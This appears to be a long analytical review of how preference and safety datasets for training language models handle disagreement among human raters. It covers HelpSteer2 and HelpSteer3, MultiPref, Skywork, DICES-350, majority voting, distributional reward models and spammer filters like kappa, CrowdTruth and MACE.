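### The case for suppressing dissenting labels

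Developers of these methods can reasonably argue that labeling mistakes are common and that a model trained on them gets worse for everyone, including people with unusual tastes. Someone who likes muted colors still does not want deformed hands, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues report fewer of these in their SDXL images. Users can also ask for an unusual style in the prompt, but prompting does not reliably fix a model that has learned from labeling mistakes.

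*Two Minds Better Than One* tested its two-model filter on human labels from HH-RLHF, with no added flips. The filter raised accuracy on held-out labels from 68.1 to 72.4 percent and on RewardBench from 66.5 to 77.6 percent. This is some evidence that the filter did not mainly remove useful information, since removing it should have lowered accuracy. But as with the 70 to 30 pair, accuracy does not show whether minority labels are missing.

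The paper cites estimates that 20 to 40 percent of public preference data is noise. It also cites reports from Anthropic and NVIDIA that raters agree only 60 to 70 percent of the time. These agreement rates alone don't support the noise estimates, since raters who made no mistakes but had different tastes could disagree just as often. Saravanan and colleagues cite research that traces much of the disagreement to unclear tasks, differences in style and refusals rather than mistakes.

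The harm from suppressing minority preferences also depends on how strongly the minority feels, which a choice between two outputs does not record. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives an example in which 90 percent of people slightly prefer one answer, rating it 1, while the other 10 percent find it offensive and rate it −10. Everyone rates the alternative 0.5, so it has the higher average rating, 0.5 against −0.1. DPO still favors the offensive answer, because under the Bradley–Terry model about 56 percent of the labels would favor it. Robust DPO with ε = 0.2 would raise that estimate to 60 percent and move the model further towards the offensive answer.

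## HelpSteer2 and MultiPref: what raters disagree about

Unlike most public preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref have individual ratings behind each label that researchers later released. These ratings show that raters often disagree about the length and format of an answer or the meaning of an unclear prompt, and less often about morals or politics.

### What HelpSteer2 left out

NVIDIA built HelpSteer2 to train reward models. About 1,000 raters in the United States scored two answers to each prompt for helpfulness and four other qualities, each on a five-point scale (Wang, Dong and colleagues, *HelpSteer2*, 2024). At least three people rated each answer. If their helpfulness scores differed by more than two points, two more people rated it.

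The researchers then kept only the three ratings that agreed most. If the helpfulness scores for either answer still differed by more than two points, they dropped the prompt and both answers, which removed about 10 percent of the samples and left 10,681 prompts. Over the whole process, they and their data vendor excluded about half of all ratings, partly by removing raters who often disagreed with others. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that raters can differ because of individual preferences, and describe the two-point limit as a balance between keeping data and reducing noise.

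Keeping the closest three ratings can hide more dissent than the limit does. If five people score an answer 5, 5, 4, 1 and 1, it stays in the dataset with an average of 4.7 and no sign that two people disliked it. Any five scores on a five-point scale include three within two points of each other, so a single answer with five ratings cannot exceed the limit. The samples that did exceed it presumably had fewer usable ratings, or raters who agreed about one answer but not the other.

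The limit also applies to scores, not rankings. If a lenient rater gives two answers 5 and 4 and a strict rater gives them 2 and 1, they agree about which answer is better, but they break the limit because their scores for each answer are three points apart. If one rater gives 5 and 3 and another gives 4 and 5, they disagree about which answer is better but stay within the limit.

### Ten causes of disagreement

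Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied the individual ratings, including those that NVIDIA had left out. They counted a pair of answers as divided if raters disagreed about which was better, unless all the preferences were slight. In HelpSteer2, they calculated each rater's preference from the difference between the two helpfulness scores, and counted a one-point difference as slight. Raters were divided on 24 percent of about 12,000 pairs. In MultiPref, 189 people compared answers directly, with four votes on each of about 10,000 pairs. They were divided on 39 percent.

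NVIDIA's limit removed only about 10 percent of the samples, so more than half of the HelpSteer2 pairs that raters disagreed about must have remained in the data, with only their three closest ratings kept.

Zhang and colleagues examined 100 randomly chosen divided pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a disagreement can have several causes.

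| Cause | Example | HelpSteer2 | MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear prompt | "Pretend you are a postgresql server": describe the server or act as one | 22% | 20% |
| Length | 356 or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 44% | 38% |
| Format | A numbered list or headings to compare two styles of hot pot | 32% | 20% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 22% | 14% |
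| Complexity | How technical an explanation of Schrödinger's cat should be | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet | 0% | 16% |
| Limits of the model's ability | Whether to attempt a garbled arithmetic problem | 4% | 4% |
| Answering or refusing | Ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government | 4% | 5% |
| Two kinds of refusal | How to reject the premise that Latinos are privileged | 0% | 20% |
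| Errors in the answers | Two faulty answers to a question about number theory | 24% | 14% |

They estimate that individual taste or an unclear prompt influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements. Even the errors in the table are mistakes by the model, not by the raters. One rater may overlook a false statement that another notices, or both may notice it and disagree about how much it matters.

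Because the samples are small, many of the percentages could be off by around ten points. When three of the researchers independently sorted another 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed only moderately. Reading two answers also shows how they differ, but not why a rater chose one of them. If a rater chose the much shorter of two answers, for example, the researchers can't tell whether the rater prefers short answers or clicked carelessly.

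### Taste in style and moral judgment

Raters disagreed on 39 percent of MultiPref pairs. Length played a part in 38 percent of those disagreements, or about 15 percent of all pairs, and safety played a part in about 6 percent of all pairs. A filter that removes disagreement from such data therefore removes more disputes about style than about what a model should do.

A few lost labels about refusals could matter more than many lost labels about formatting. A user who dislikes long answers can ask for a short one, but a user whose request the model refuses may be unable to get it to answer. Someone who thinks a model should never explain how to hit a pet also cannot change how it answers other people.

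The share of moral disputes depends heavily on the prompts. More than 95 percent of HelpSteer2's prompts come from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT, and NVIDIA asked its raters to flag unsafe content. This probably explains why the sample contained no disputes about safety. MultiPref includes prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, many of which people wrote to provoke a harmful answer.

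Zhang and colleagues do not report which groups of raters held which views. Also, when four raters split two against two, neither side is a minority. The study is good evidence that agreement filters remove real preferences, but it does not show that they remove one group's preferences more than another's.

### Reward models are decisive about divided pairs

A reward model trained on every rater's label may still not learn where people disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on each dataset, using either the majority label for each pair or every rater's label separately. They measured how strongly each model favored one answer over the other on roughly 500 new pairs per dataset. The table gives the average probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigned to the answer it favored, where 0.5 means no preference.

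| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters agree which answer is better | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Most raters call a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Raters are divided | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Divided, with clear preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels was as decisive about divided pairs as about agreed ones. Training on all labels made the model less decisive overall, but still about equally decisive on divided and agreed pairs. On HelpSteer2, the gap between divided and agreed pairs was only 0.03 to 0.04.

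Both versions were less decisive about ties than about divided pairs. This makes sense if ties are mostly pairs of similar answers, while the answers in divided pairs differ in some obvious way, such as length (356 words against 53), that leads the model to prefer one of them.

In the earlier calculation, log loss recovered a 70 to 30 split when there were many labels for the same pair. Here each pair had only a few labels, and the model had to predict from the text alone whether people would disagree about a new pair. It matched only 65 to 68 percent of individual labels, so a larger model with more data might separate the two kinds of pair better.

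Even with the lower estimates from training on all labels, the less popular answer would remain very unlikely at β = 0.1. The odds against it would fall from about a million to one (at an estimate of 0.80) to about 800 to one (at 0.66).

### Predicting a range of opinions

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, so it cannot distinguish an answer that everyone finds mediocre from one that half of the raters love and half dislike. Zhang and colleagues instead trained a model to predict a normal distribution of scores for each answer, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The difference between the scores of A and B then also has a normal distribution:

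mean = μ(A) − μ(B)

variance = σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρσ(A)σ(B)

The correlation ρ is higher when more raters call the pair a tie, because raters tend to give similar answers similar scores. The model uses ρ only during training.

A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 as a slight preference for A, and anything higher as a clear preference for A. The negative ranges work the same way for B. The area under the curve between two limits gives the predicted share of raters who would choose that label. Training brings these predicted shares closer to the shares in the data, so split votes help determine the predicted spread.

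The two pairs in this table have the same average difference but different spreads.

| Mean difference | Standard deviation of the difference | A clearly better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B clearly better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 2 | 40% | 20% | 17% | 12% | 11% |

A Bradley–Terry model with a score difference of 1 would give A a 0.73 probability of being preferred in both cases. The distributional model predicts that almost no raters prefer B in the first case and nearly a quarter do in the second.

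To find divided pairs, the researchers compared the difference between the means with the predicted spreads. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen divided pair as more contested than a randomly chosen other pair. Guessing scores 0.5. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority labels scored 0.46 and the distributional model 0.62. On HelpSteer2, the best ordinary model scored 0.49. The best result, 0.65, came from a distributional variant that predicts how many raters would give an answer each score from 1 to 5. The distributional models lost little or no accuracy in predicting which answer people prefer.

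Part of the gain reflects how poorly the ordinary models did. The test treated a small difference in scores as a sign that raters disagreed, but the models give the smallest differences to ties. Reversing the predictions of the model trained on all MultiPref labels would have raised its AUROC from 0.44 to 0.56.

A score of 0.65 is too low for reliable decisions about single pairs. Developers also cannot tell from the predicted spread whether raters differ in taste or some of them missed an error. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could use it to handle divided pairs specially or remove them from training, but removal would again discard the dissenting labels.

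### Removing divided questions from benchmarks

AI judges also pick winners when people disagree about which response is better. Using a standard judging prompt, Zhang and colleagues found that a judge declared a winner in 74 percent of the MultiPref pairs where raters disagreed and 73 percent of those where they agreed. This can penalize a developer whose model is consistently cautious, for example by asking what the user meant or refusing whenever some people would consider an answer unsafe.

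They used the distributional model to search for such cases in WildBench, a benchmark built from real users' requests. They ranked the prompts by how often they expected raters to give the leading models' answers the lowest or highest score, and examined the 50 most divisive. In 21 of these, some models complied and others refused, and the judge always preferred the answer that complied. Another eight prompts were unclear, and in six of those one model asked for clarification. Its answer lost five times.

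Zhang and colleagues therefore propose that general benchmarks include only prompts on which people largely agree. This is fair when a benchmark is meant to measure ability and people disagree because the prompt is unclear. A model that asks a sensible clarifying question has shown no less skill than one that guesses, so counting the question as a loss makes the score less accurate.

Removing the 21 prompts about complying or refusing is harder to defend. Users and regulators may want to know how a model handles contested requests, and without these prompts the benchmark would not show whether a model refuses or complies too often. Readers would also miss the judge's consistent preference for compliance. Benchmark designers could instead report results separately for prompts that divide raters, showing how often each model complies, refuses or asks for clarification, without naming a winner.

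The model that ranked the WildBench prompts predicts scores on HelpSteer2's scale, and HelpSteer2's raters all lived in the United States. A question that divides people in other countries but not people in the United States could therefore stay in the benchmark with one answer treated as better.

### How newer datasets treat disagreement

NVIDIA kept its filter when it built a larger dataset, which Wang, Zeng and colleagues describe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025). More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions compared over 40,000 pairs of answers to prompts, some of which were programming questions or were written in one of 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie.

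The researchers again kept the three closest ratings and dropped the pair if these still differed by more than two points. They say such a difference could mean that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters missed something important. For the remaining pairs, they averaged the three ratings and rounded to the nearest whole number. If two people slightly prefer A and one slightly prefers B, the result is zero, which is a tie. Ties remain in the published data, but the researchers did not train their reward models on them.

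Suppose again that 70 percent of people prefer A, and that everyone rates their favorite as "better", two points from zero. With three raters per pair, any split vote exceeds the limit, so only unanimous votes remain, and these favor A by about 93 to 7. With five raters, the three closest ratings always come from the majority, and the recorded votes favor A by about 84 to 16. Both are more one-sided than the 78 to 22 from a simple majority vote among three. At β = 0.1, the odds of A to B would rise from 4,800 to 1 to about 13 million to 1 with five raters, and to about 110 billion to 1 with three.

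Whether a disagreement passes the filter also depends on how strongly raters express their preferences. Two opposing raters who choose −1 and 1 are within the limit, but two who choose −2 and 2 are not. Raters gave more hedged judgments in the multilingual part of the dataset, which a different vendor managed, so the filter can keep a disagreement there that it would remove elsewhere.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* reports agreement of 0.89 between raters, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and attributes this partly to the filter. Zhang and colleagues found agreement of 0.39 for the unfiltered preferences in HelpSteer2 and 0.27 for those in MultiPref, on the same scale. The datasets differ in other ways, but removing the most distant ratings would raise measured agreement even if people answered at random.

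Skywork AI goes further by using models to decide which labels to keep. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, fewer than 20 people, including some of the researchers, checked labels using criteria that language models had drafted for each pair. The models also rated how controversial each pair was. The team prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs when a person could not decide which answer was better.

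In the second stage, the team trained a "gold" reward model on the labels people had checked. One filter kept a pair only if its label agreed with the gold model and with either AI judges or another reward model. The judgments of fewer than 20 people therefore helped shape a dataset of 26 million pairs.

The team also tried reversing the labels of discarded pairs and training on them. This raised its best reward model's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. On one of these benchmarks, which uses 16,000 votes by real users, the model's accuracy rose from 77.3 to 79.8 percent. In a check of random samples, people agreed with 86 percent of the labels that the filter kept and 92 percent of those it reversed. That is good evidence that most of the reversals matched the checkers' preferences. But if the checkers would disagree with 8 percent of the 14 million reversals, about 1.1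 million of the new labels would be wrong by their standard.

Most of these reversals probably did not override a human's judgment. The team put all human-labeled pairs into the first stage, which handled fewer than a million pairs, so the second-stage labels came from AI models or automatic methods. Liu and colleagues still concede that their criteria "may not fully capture minority preferences" and that some discarded pairs may be correct and useful.

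They also give a reason for avoiding conflicting labels, based on early experiments in which reward models trained on opposite preferences tended to learn superficial cues, such as text format. Adding a description of what each label was meant to reward helped prevent this. A developer could keep both sides of a disagreement in the same way, because "the short answer is better for someone who wants brevity" does not contradict "the long answer is better for someone who wants detail". HelpSteer3's raters already wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice, and a developer could draw the descriptions from these.

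Much less is public about the human preference data behind commercial models. Wang and colleagues noted in 2024 that Meta had disclosed little about Llama 2's preference data beyond its size of over a million comparisons. For Llama 3, Meta gave only a combined total of 10 million examples for fine-tuning and preference training. Without the exclusion rules and individual ratings, outsiders cannot tell what the raters disagreed about or how many of the disputed pairs a company removed.

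## Five ways of handling disagreement in toxicity ratings

Zhang and colleagues identified what raters disagree about, but they did not compare chat models trained with and without the disputed labels. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They trained models repeatedly on the same human ratings, changing only how they combined conflicting ratings. Models trained on every rating became the least toxic, and models trained only on unanimous ratings hardly improved. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement "carries meaningful signal". But the methods also used very different amounts of data, which probably explains much of the result.

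### The ratings and the models

The researchers recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to judge 1,761 prompt–response pairs. The prompts all concerned gender, and many came from collections meant to provoke harmful or biased answers. One prompt was a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". A model without safety filtering wrote the responses and was sometimes instructed to answer as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy.

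Each participant read five responses and rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed that each was toxic. They did the same for emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 5,475 toxicity ratings, about three per response. The researchers had excluded about a quarter of recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving uniform answers, so carelessness should explain less of the remaining disagreement than in most datasets.

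They then used DPO to train seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, treating the better-rated response as the preferred one. All seven were "uncensored" versions, which rarely refuse a request. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the trained models' answers from 0 to 1. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with its scores for toxicity and emotional awareness 85 percent of the time.

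The table shows what each treatment does to a response that three people rate 1, 1 and 4 for toxicity. The last column gives the change in toxicity compared with the untrained models, pooled across all seven models.

| Treatment | What remains of the ratings 1, 1 and 4 | Labels in total | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 1, 1 and 4 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded | 2 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
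| Majority vote | 1 | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One random rating | 1, or 4 one time in three | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full agreement only | nothing | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53 percent more than majority voting did, and about six times as much as requiring full agreement.

### How much of the gap is lost data

Ali and colleagues do not report the sizes of the five training sets, so the label counts in the table are calculated from their totals. Raters disagreed in 85.3 percent of cases, averaged over the five qualities, which leaves about 260 unanimous responses out of 1,761. The full-agreement models therefore learned from about a twentieth as many labels as the models trained on everything.

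The number of usable comparisons may have shrunk even more. Each DPO comparison needs two responses, and if each response independently has a 15 percent chance of a unanimous rating, both would be kept only about 2 percent of the time.

Requiring full agreement is also very strict on a five-point scale. If one person chooses "disagree" and another chooses "strongly disagree", both think the response is not toxic, but the rule discards it. Three people answering at random would all pick the same point only 4 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent if they had two options.

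The random treatment gives a better estimate of the effect of losing data. It keeps one randomly chosen rating per response, so dissenting ratings remain in roughly their original proportion. It reduced toxicity by only 0.146, which is 0.096 less than keeping every rating did. Suppressed dissent can't explain this gap, because random selection doesn't favor the majority.

Majority voting uses the same number of labels as random selection and did slightly better. If the full dataset worked so well because of its dissenting labels, majority voting should have done worse than random selection. The 53 percent figure is therefore weaker evidence about dissent, since random selection fell at least as far short of the full dataset.

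Comparing majority voting with random selection does not fully isolate the effect of losing minority views. A majority vote also cancels some raters' mistakes, and that gain could hide a loss from missing minority views. With so few raters, many "majority" labels are also random choices, because Ali and colleagues broke ties at random. Two raters who disagree always tie, as do three who give three different scores. *Whose Gold?* (2026) describes the same problem in MultiPref, where two experts and two crowdworkers judged each pair. The two experts disagreed 50.1 percent of the time, so a tie-breaking rule would decide the expert "majority" on half of the dataset.

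Lost data may not fully explain the weak result for full agreement either. After training on the unanimous ratings, Qwen3-14B lost 5.5 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, more than under any other treatment. Too little data alone should have left its score about the same. But five of the other six models changed by less than 1.5 points, so the drop may be peculiar to Qwen3-14B.

### Why averaging does almost as well

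Averaging also leaves one label per response, yet it reduced toxicity nearly as much as keeping every rating, so the number of labels can't be the whole explanation. The number of ratings that influence the labels fits the results better. All 5,475 ratings affect the averages, whereas random selection ignores two thirds of them and majority voting ignores the outvoted ones.

Suppose one response has toxicity ratings of 1, 1 and 4 and another has 1, 1 and 1. Under majority voting, both get a 1, so the model is not trained to prefer either. Averaging gives the first response a 2, so the model learns that the second is less toxic. The average doesn't show that the raters disagreed, but the dissenting rating still affects it.

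Averages are also more reliable than single ratings. Suppose two responses differ by one point in their true average toxicity, and individual ratings vary around that average with a standard deviation of 1.2. Comparing one random rating of each response puts them in the right order about 72 percent of the time. Comparing the average of three ratings of each does so about 85 percent of the time, ignoring rounding. Averages would have this advantage even if every difference between raters were a mistake.

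Finer distinctions on the rating scale seem to matter less. Toxicity still fell by 0.225 when the researchers kept all ratings but merged them into three levels. It fell by 0.198 when they dropped the neutral ratings, which again removed data, and reduced the rest to yes or no.

So the experiment supports using every rater's judgment, but it gives little reason to prefer contradictory labels to an average. Contradictory labels would matter if the model had to learn the range of opinions about a response, which an average does not show.

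### Training on one group's ratings

In the same study, Ali and colleagues write that men rated responses as 18 percent less toxic than women did. The 18 percent comes from an odds ratio of 0.82, not a difference in average scores. If 40 percent of women called a response toxic, their model would predict that about 35 percent of comparable men would too.

Conservatives had 27 percent higher odds than liberals of rating a response as more emotionally aware, and Black participants had 44 percent higher odds than White participants. Neither political views nor ethnicity had a significant effect on the toxicity ratings.

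Most of the disagreement was therefore within these groups. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement on toxicity was only 0.38 among women and 0.38 among men. It ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 within the political and ethnic groups. Majority voting on such data mostly overrules individuals who differ from others in their own group.

To see whether group differences carry over into models, the researchers trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group.

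| Ratings used for training | Quality scored | Difference between the models | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal instead of conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.010 |
| White instead of Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.001 |
| Female instead of male | Toxicity | −0.035 | 0.002 |

GPT-4o-mini scored emotional awareness as present or absent, so the first two differences amount to about five more emotionally aware answers per hundred. The difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings is about a seventh of the effect of training on all ratings.

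In each comparison, the model trained on the stricter group's ratings scored better. For example, liberals rated the responses lower on emotional awareness than conservatives did, and the model trained on their ratings showed more of it. This is good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model, since the researchers kept the amount of data equal.

GPT-4o-mini gave a lower score to the answers of the model trained on Black participants' ratings, but Black participants might well prefer those answers. Ali and colleagues did not ask any of the groups to rate the finished models, so the scores do not show that one group's feedback is better.

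### What a toxicity score leaves out

Toxicity scores are a poor measure of whether a model respects disagreement, though lowering toxicity is a reasonable goal for models that insult people. A model that politely refused to answer every question would have a toxicity score close to zero. A model can also lower its score by following the raters who object most. If seven people in ten find a blunt joke harmless and three find it toxic, a model that stops telling such jokes gets a better score.

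Training on emotional-awareness ratings instead of toxicity ratings also reduced toxicity, by about 0.146, as much as training on one random toxicity rating per response. Uncensored models probably have so much room for improvement that almost any feedback favoring considerate answers helps. If so, a drop in the score doesn't show that a model has learned the finer points on which raters differ.

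A single AI judge cannot easily stand in for different groups, even when a researcher tells it whom to represent. In *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models a prompt along with a demographic profile and asked how safe the prompt was. The profile had little effect on the scores, least of all on GPT-4o's. Naseem and colleagues count this as a strength because it makes the scores consistent. But it is a weakness when measuring how well a model serves each group, since the people in this study did differ by group.

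Keeping a minority's labels in the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will follow them either. In *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), DPO raised the margins of majority preferences during training, while those of minority preferences stayed negative and kept falling. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) compared three classifiers for hateful posts, one of which learned to predict each rater's label separately. On posts that divided the raters, about 70 percent of the classifiers' predictions matched the majority label. Copying a random rater would match it nearly as often, two thirds of the time, when the vote is two to one. Still, the classifier that predicted each rater separately reflected the minority no better than the others did.

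### Later studies and a fairer comparison

Several studies from 2026 compare similar methods, though none reruns all five with equal amounts of data. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the development of a commercial chat model that plays user-created characters. Three raters judged each pair of answers, and the developers trained reward models on the unanimous pairs, on all labels or on one random label per pair. On new unanimous pairs, the three versions of the main reward model scored 70.9, 70.6 and 71.0 percent, respectively, compared with 66.8 percent before training.

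Here the unanimous set did as well as the others despite being smaller. The raters were choosing between two answers, so they would have agreed far more often than people using a five-point scale, and the filter would have removed less. The developers conclude that labels from a single rater are good enough for training on engaging conversation. They also tested the models on one random rater's label per pair, which added the disputed pairs. On this test, the three versions scored 59.0, 58.9 and 60.2 percent, compared with 59.0 percent before training. The developers attribute the low scores to noise in the single labels, but real differences in taste would also keep them low.

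Keeping the dissenting votes helped in *PlurVA-LLM-2026 Shared Task Track-1* (2026), an entry in a competition on aligning models with different values. Five people had answered each of 366 multiple-choice questions in Indonesian. Training on all five votes gave an accuracy of 68.9 percent, compared with 65.1 percent for training on only the majority answer. But using all the votes also meant training on 1,830 examples instead of 366, which may explain some or all of the gain.

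*RA-DPO* (2026) comes closer to separating the effect of agreement from that of quantity. It uses DPO to train models to detect sexism in text that six people had labeled. Training on a selected tenth of the data, all of it unanimous, gave a result 3.3 percentage points worse than training on a random draw from the whole pool. A random draw from the unanimous examples was 3.0 points worse. The gap disappeared when the selection kept the original mix of agreed and disputed examples. This suggests that disputed examples are useful in themselves, at least for classification. They may help because they lie near the boundary between sexist and acceptable text, like the hard images in Sorscher and colleagues' experiments, rather than because the model learns to respect both opinions.

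Majority voting may discard answers that most raters accept, as well as minority views. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a prompt as acceptable or not, with three people judging each prompt. On 79 percent of the 107 prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one of them. Chua and colleagues relate this to Malaysia's cultural variety, but participants accepted 65 percent of all answers, and accepting answers at random at that rate would also have given about 80 percent of prompts two or more answers with majority support.

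To test majority voting fairly, researchers could repeat each majority label as many times as the response had ratings. The majority-vote dataset and the original ratings would then both have 5,475 labels for the same 1,761 responses, and would differ only in whether the dissenting ratings had been replaced. To test keeping only responses with full agreement, researchers could compare training on the 260 unanimous responses with training on many random sets of 260, using the same balance of toxic and harmless responses and the same number of training steps.

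They would also have to decide whether to match the number of responses or the number of ratings. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) simulated fixed labeling budgets on three datasets of emotions in conversation. In all 15 settings, spreading the labels over more items was better than collecting several labels for fewer items, and the difference was significant in 14. A comparison that matches only the number of ratings could therefore favor the wrong treatment, because a thousand ratings of 1,000 responses are not equivalent to a thousand ratings of 300 responses.

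Measuring whether dissenters lose anything would require new ratings from people. Researchers could hold back some of each participant's ratings and check how well each model predicts them, using log loss because it penalizes a model for giving minority ratings too little probability. They could also ask the people whose ratings a majority vote had overruled to compare the finished models without knowing how each was trained.

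## Removing unreliable raters from safety and opinion data

Majority voting overrules raters one answer at a time. Developers can also discard everything a rater contributed, usually because they suspect the rater of clicking through the task for the pay. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA and its vendor similarly excluded raters who often disagreed with others. This filter improves the data if careless raters disagree with others more than careful raters do. But careful raters with unusual views also disagree often, and the filter removes all their answers, including those nobody disputed.

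In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured how often filters make this mistake. They considered 22 datasets but could use only two, because most of the others had no record of which raters were spammers or no longer had the spammers' answers. Neither dataset contains choices between outputs, but the filters would score raters the same way if the labels were preferences.

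### Two datasets with known spammers

To build DICES-350, the first dataset in *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States to judge the same 350 conversations. In each conversation, someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A rating counted as unsafe if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias and similar problems. The researchers then removed 19 raters by hand, for reasons such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label.

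The rater counts before and after filtering imply that it removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. In the study by Ali and colleagues, men rated responses as less toxic than women did, so removing more men could make the remaining ratings slightly stricter. But if the removed men had not read the conversations, the dataset lost no opinions.

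The second dataset is a survey of 207 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They used a seven-point scale to answer 16 questions about their experience of this work, and the researchers who ran the survey flagged 40 of the workers as spammers.

### How the filters score a rater

Fleisig and colleagues tested three filters that use only the labels. Each filter scores every rater, and the researcher decides how many of the lowest-scoring raters to remove.

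The simplest filter uses Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two raters agree with how often they would agree by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A rater's score is their average kappa with all the other raters. As in the earlier agreement figures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

CrowdTruth scores each rater by multiplying two measures of agreement, one with everyone else's combined answers and one with each other rater's answers in turn. Disagreement lowers a rater's score less on items that divide people, which partly protects dissenters. But agreement with high-scoring raters counts for more, and the program recalculates the scores until they settle, so people who side with the majority gain influence over everyone's score.

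MACE, short for Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation, assumes that every item has one true label. For each item, a rater either gives that label or "spams" by picking a label out of habit:

P(label) = θ × [1 if it is the true label, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ζ(label)

Here θ is the rater's competence and ζ describes the habit, such as answering "safe" nine times out of ten. The program estimates the true labels, θ and ζ together from everyone's answers. If there are only two labels, ζ("safe") and ζ("unsafe") add up to one, and the formula simplifies to

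θ = P(answers "safe" when that is true) + P(answers "unsafe" when that is true) − 1

Suppose 100 people rate 100 conversations. Ninety raters call the same 20 conversations unsafe. The other ten are stricter and call those 20 and another 40 unsafe. The table compares them with two spammers, one who always answers "safe" and one who answers at random.

| Rater | Same answer as a typical rater | Kappa with a typical rater | MACE competence |
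|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Strict | 60% | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Always "safe" | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Random | about 50% | about 0 | about 0 |

The strict raters are as careful as the typical ones, but they score far lower on every measure. MACE assumes that each item has one correct label, so it can only treat their 40 extra "unsafe" labels as spam. Kappa and MACE do rank both spammers below the strict raters, so a researcher who stops after two removals loses no honest opinions. CrowdTruth does not correct for chance agreement, so it would score the spammer who always answers "safe" above the strict raters, and all ten strict raters would be removed before that spammer.

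### What the filters removed

The first test measured the share of raters each filter correctly classified as spammers or honest. Removing nobody treats every rater as honest, which is correct for 85 percent of raters in DICES-350 and 81 percent in the survey. Each removal raises this share if the rater is a spammer and lowers it otherwise, so a filter beats removing nobody only if more than half of the raters it removes are spammers.

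No filter managed this on the survey at any setting. On DICES-350, kappa and MACE did when they removed fewer than a tenth of the raters, and they were most accurate at 2 to 4 percent. CrowdTruth quickly fell below the baseline. Even removing 4 percent of the raters takes out only about five people, which leaves at least 14 of the 19 spammers.

The filters also reduced the variety of opinions. Fleisig and colleagues measured variety by the entropy of the answers to each item, which is zero when everyone agrees. Entropy generally fell as each filter removed more people, most of all with CrowdTruth, but not when the researchers removed people at random. A second measure, the standard deviation of all the labels, fell under every filter on the survey but only under CrowdTruth on DICES-350.

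Every filter eventually moved the average answers away from those of the honest raters. On the survey, the averages barely changed until a filter had removed about 5 percent of the raters. Some drift is unavoidable because an average over fewer people is less precise, but this lower precision doesn't explain the loss of variety. Fleisig and colleagues conclude that researchers who filter by labels alone should remove fewer than 5 percent of raters.

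### Spammers who are less random than honest raters

The filters work best against people who click at random. All three were good at finding artificial spammers of this kind, which the researchers had added, but much worse at finding ones who always gave the most common answer. Against that second kind, filtering with CrowdTruth or kappa never worked better than removing nobody. MACE found every one of them in DICES-350 but failed on the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so someone who always chose it looked perfectly competent.

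Kappa's failure is odd, because its formula gives a score of zero when one rater always gives the same answer and the other doesn't. The failure may be an artifact of the test, in which the artificial spammers all gave the same answer every time. Kappa is undefined between two such raters.

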